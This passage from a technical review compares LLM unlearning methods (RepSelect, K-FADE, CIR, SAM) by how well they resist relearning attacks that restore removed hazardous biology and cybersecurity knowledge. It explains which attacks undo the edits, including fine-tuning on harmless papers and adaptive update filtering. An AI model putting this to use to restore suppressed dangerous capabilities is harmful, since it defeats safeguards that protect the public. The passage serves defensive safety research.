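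RepSelect also resisted prompts containing five solved examples. On the biology questions, Llama scored 0.517 without unlearning, 0.511 after NPO, 0.148 after the next-best method and 0.001 after RepSelect. Sondej and colleagues tuned the models separately for this test, so it doesn't show that a single model resists both prompts and training equally well. The score of 0.001 is suspiciously low. A model that merely lacked the facts would likely still assign the right answer some probability, so the edit may have disrupted how the model handles such questions.

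Two attacks used knowledge of how RepSelect works. In one, the attacker applied RepSelect's filter to the relearning updates, which concentrated them in the directions that RepSelect had changed. This raised Llama's answer probability from 1.7% to 2.3%, compared with 3.3% for ordinary fine-tuning. In the other, the attacker deleted the 512 leading directions and trained only in the remaining directions, which also recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. When the unlearned model wrote its own answers after the attack, their word overlap with the correct answers was 16.9%, compared with 28.3% for the original model and 25.2% for NPO.

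### The recommended variant as a Gauss-Newton step

After the main experiments, Sondej and colleagues found a better version of the filter. It computes the singular values from the retain set's gradient and divides by their squares. This brings RepSelect close to the step K-FADE takes.

With K-FAC's approximation to the retain set's curvature, G ⊗ A, the Gauss-Newton step for a forget gradient Q is

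ΔW ∝ G⁻¹QA⁻¹

This divides each part of Q by an eigenvalue of G on the output side and an eigenvalue of A on the input side. RepSelect doesn't compute G or A. It has only the gradient R, the sum of gₜaₜᵀ over the tokens t of the retain set. Multiplying R by its own transpose gives

RᵀR = Σₜ Σₜ′ (gₜ · gₜ′) aₜaₜ′ᵀ

If different tokens' contributions are unrelated, the terms of RᵀR with t ≠ t′ mostly cancel, leaving the sum of ‖gₜ‖²aₜaₜᵀ. This sum is proportional to A under K-FAC's assumption that inputs and gradients are independent. By the same argument, RRᵀ is roughly proportional to G. The eigenvalues of RᵀR and RRᵀ are the squares of R's singular values, so the filter has to divide by sᵢ² to match the Gauss-Newton step, and dividing by sᵢ corrects too little.

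The match is rough because R has a single list of singular values, which the filter uses on both sides, while A and G can have quite different eigenvalues. The filter also treats every direction outside the top 512 as if it had the same curvature as the 512th, which works like damping.

The new version, which measures curvature on the retain set, did better than the forget-set version with the same squared filter on three of the five datasets, in all three models. For example, for facts about real people in Qwen3.5 9B, the answer probability after the attack was 23.8% instead of 37.5%. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity, the two versions stayed within 0.8 points of each other, perhaps because the retain set was also biology or computing text and shared its leading directions with the forget set.

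### Removed, or hidden one fact at a time

These results are the strongest in this line of work, but a model can also pass the split-set test if unlearning has hidden each fact separately instead of removing it. CIR, MCU and RepSelect are all designed to make changes specific to each fact, so their models could pass either way. Comparing these models' relearning speed with the learning speed of a model never trained on the facts could show whether the facts were removed or hidden.

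Hiding each fact separately would still have practical value, because an attacker who must already have a fact to recover it gains little from the model. But the developer has to list the facts too. The forget sets for CIR and RepSelect restate the answers to the benchmark questions, including the held-out ones, so the experiments show that the methods can make a model forget a few hundred known facts. Sondej and Yang estimate that making a model safe in biology and cybersecurity would require unlearning orders of magnitude more, and they point out that the list experts would have to write would itself be dangerous.

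Some of the remaining recovery may come from the attack teaching the model to guess the longest option, rather than from restored knowledge. The right answer was the longest option in 52% of the 21 cybersecurity questions on which the attack raised CIR's accuracy, compared with 14% of seven other questions.

### Why K-FADE's changes are so easy to undo

RepSelect's recommended variant and K-FADE take approximately the same step, so the formula can't explain why their results differ. Their experiments differ in almost every other respect.

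| | K-FADE | CIR | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology forget set | About 10,000 passages from research papers | Three short sentences per fact | Three short sentences per fact |
| Text that defines the directions | Wikipedia articles | The forget set | The forget set, or biology web pages |
| MLP layers changed | 3 to 6 | 6 to 12 | All |
| Main attack | Up to 1,600 passages | 100 passes over 80% of the facts | 10 passes over half the facts |
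| Score | Multiple-choice accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Probability of the answer's text |

The adapter is the easiest explanation to rule out. CIR doesn't use one, and when Sondej and colleagues ran RepSelect without it, they found no loss of resistance on hazardous biology or cybersecurity, although the adapter mattered for the other three datasets.

Attack strength is also an unlikely explanation. In tests by McKinney and colleagues, training on harmless biology papers was enough to undo K-FADE. RepSelect's model was trained for ten passes on 282 biology web pages, and its answer probability rose by 0.1 points. The two attacks may still differ in learning rate or passage length, and the models were different. The choice of score doesn't explain much either, because CIR held up on multiple-choice questions.

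The amount of damage might matter. K-FADE's average KL divergence was 0.029 on everyday instructions, while RepSelect stopped at 0.01 on WikiText. These numbers aren't directly comparable because they come from different text, but RepSelect stayed resistant at limits well above 0.029.

K-FADE's choice of layers may account for some of the difference. In one experiment, Sondej and Yang applied CIR to different parts of a 32-layer model. Cybersecurity accuracy after relearning was 37.4% for layers 6 to 12 and 47.4% for layers 0 to 6, which include K-FADE's layers. Nobody has reported the same comparison for K-FADE.

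The forget sets differ more. Most text in a virology paper is ordinary English and biology. K-FADE averages the gradient over 2,500 passages, so the content they share adds up, while a detail found in only one passage has a weight of 1/2,500. The gradient may therefore mainly reflect the general subject of virology. Short sentences that contain little besides the hazardous fact produce a more specific gradient, and Sondej and Yang found that cutting unnecessary text greatly reduced the damage from unlearning. They did not test this with K-FADE.

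The choice of text used to identify the flat directions probably matters most. The σ² in the recovery formula comes from the attacker's data, and directions that are flat on Wikipedia articles may be steep on biology papers. Suppose cσ² is 0.00001 on Wikipedia articles and 0.05 on biology papers. After 200 steps, training on Wikipedia would reverse 0.2% of the change, and training on biology papers would reverse more than 99.9%. This would explain why K-FADE held up better against Wikipedia than against biology papers. CIR and RepSelect avoid directions that biology text itself uses heavily, so training on biology text reverses less of their changes.

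This explanation fits the evidence but remains untested. A direct test would run K-FADE again with its curvature measured on harmless biology papers, then repeat the attack. An even easier check would be to measure how fast the cybersecurity knowledge returns, since K-FADE's cybersecurity steps already used harmless cybersecurity text alongside Wikipedia. Sondej and colleagues compare their filter with protection that works directly on weight updates, but that experiment blocked individual weights, so it is only weak evidence about K-FAC.

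### Sharp regions and sharpness-aware unlearning

A rival explanation for the weakness is that unlearning leaves the weights in a sharp region, where a small move in the wrong direction brings back the unwanted behaviour, so an attacker needs very little training. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) showed that after NPO had suppressed hazardous biology knowledge in Zephyr-7B, one pass over 20 to 60 samples from the forget set restored it.

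Their remedy adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. Let ℓ_f be the forget objective, which is low when the model has forgotten. Instead of minimizing ℓ_f at the current weights, SAM minimizes its worst value within a small distance ρ:

minimize over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ℓ_f(θ + δ)

The perturbation δ plays the part of the attacker. For a small ρ, the worst perturbation follows the gradient, so δ = ρ∇ℓ_f/‖∇ℓ_f‖. Substituting this into a first-order expansion gives

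ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖

The second term penalizes large gradients. Its derivative is ρHv, where H is the Hessian of the forget objective and v is the unit vector along its gradient, so each step depends on curvature. Fan and colleagues say that training drives Hv towards zero. Strictly, training stops where ∇ℓ_f + ρHv = 0, and Hv can be large there if the gradient is large.

The two accounts overlap because, in the quadratic approximation, an attacker's gradient is λd, so moving a given distance d along a flat direction (small λ) also leaves the attacker with a small gradient. But SAM uses only the forget objective and does nothing to avoid directions that ordinary text uses. Its simulated attacker also takes a single small step, whereas a real one can take hundreds.

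Fan and colleagues report that SAM and other ways of smoothing the loss consistently improved resistance to relearning on WMDP and on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning copyrighted text, and helped against adversarial prompts. Tests by other groups had more mixed results. The table shows scores after relearning, in percent, from experiments by Xiao and colleagues.

| Method | Cyber, without SAM | Cyber, with SAM | Biology, without SAM | Biology, with SAM |
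|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 57.1 | 57.7 | 66.7 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 | 53.5 | 49.8 | 49.0 |
| RMU + CIR | 50.5 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 33.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 37.2 | 28.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 |

SAM did little for NPO or RMU alone, but it sometimes helped a great deal when combined with CIR. SAM with CIR reached 28.5% on cybersecurity, better than the 31.6% that MCU achieved on the same base, although Xiao and colleagues describe CIR with MCU as the best combination overall. SAM also improved RMU with CIR on biology, but MMLU fell from 63.7% to 57.2%.

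Sondej and colleagues also tested NPO with SAM on hazardous biology. After relearning, the answer probability was 15.6% with SAM, compared with 14.8% for NPO alone and 3.8% for RepSelect. They reused settings tuned for NPO alone, which had barely unlearned anything within their damage limit, so there was little unlearning for SAM to protect.

If sharpness were the main reason relearning succeeds, SAM should have helped NPO and RMU more than it did. The results suggest that SAM is more useful as an addition to methods that already avoid shared directions. Outside researchers have tested CIR and SAM, but the figures given here for MCU and RepSelect come from the methods' own developers.
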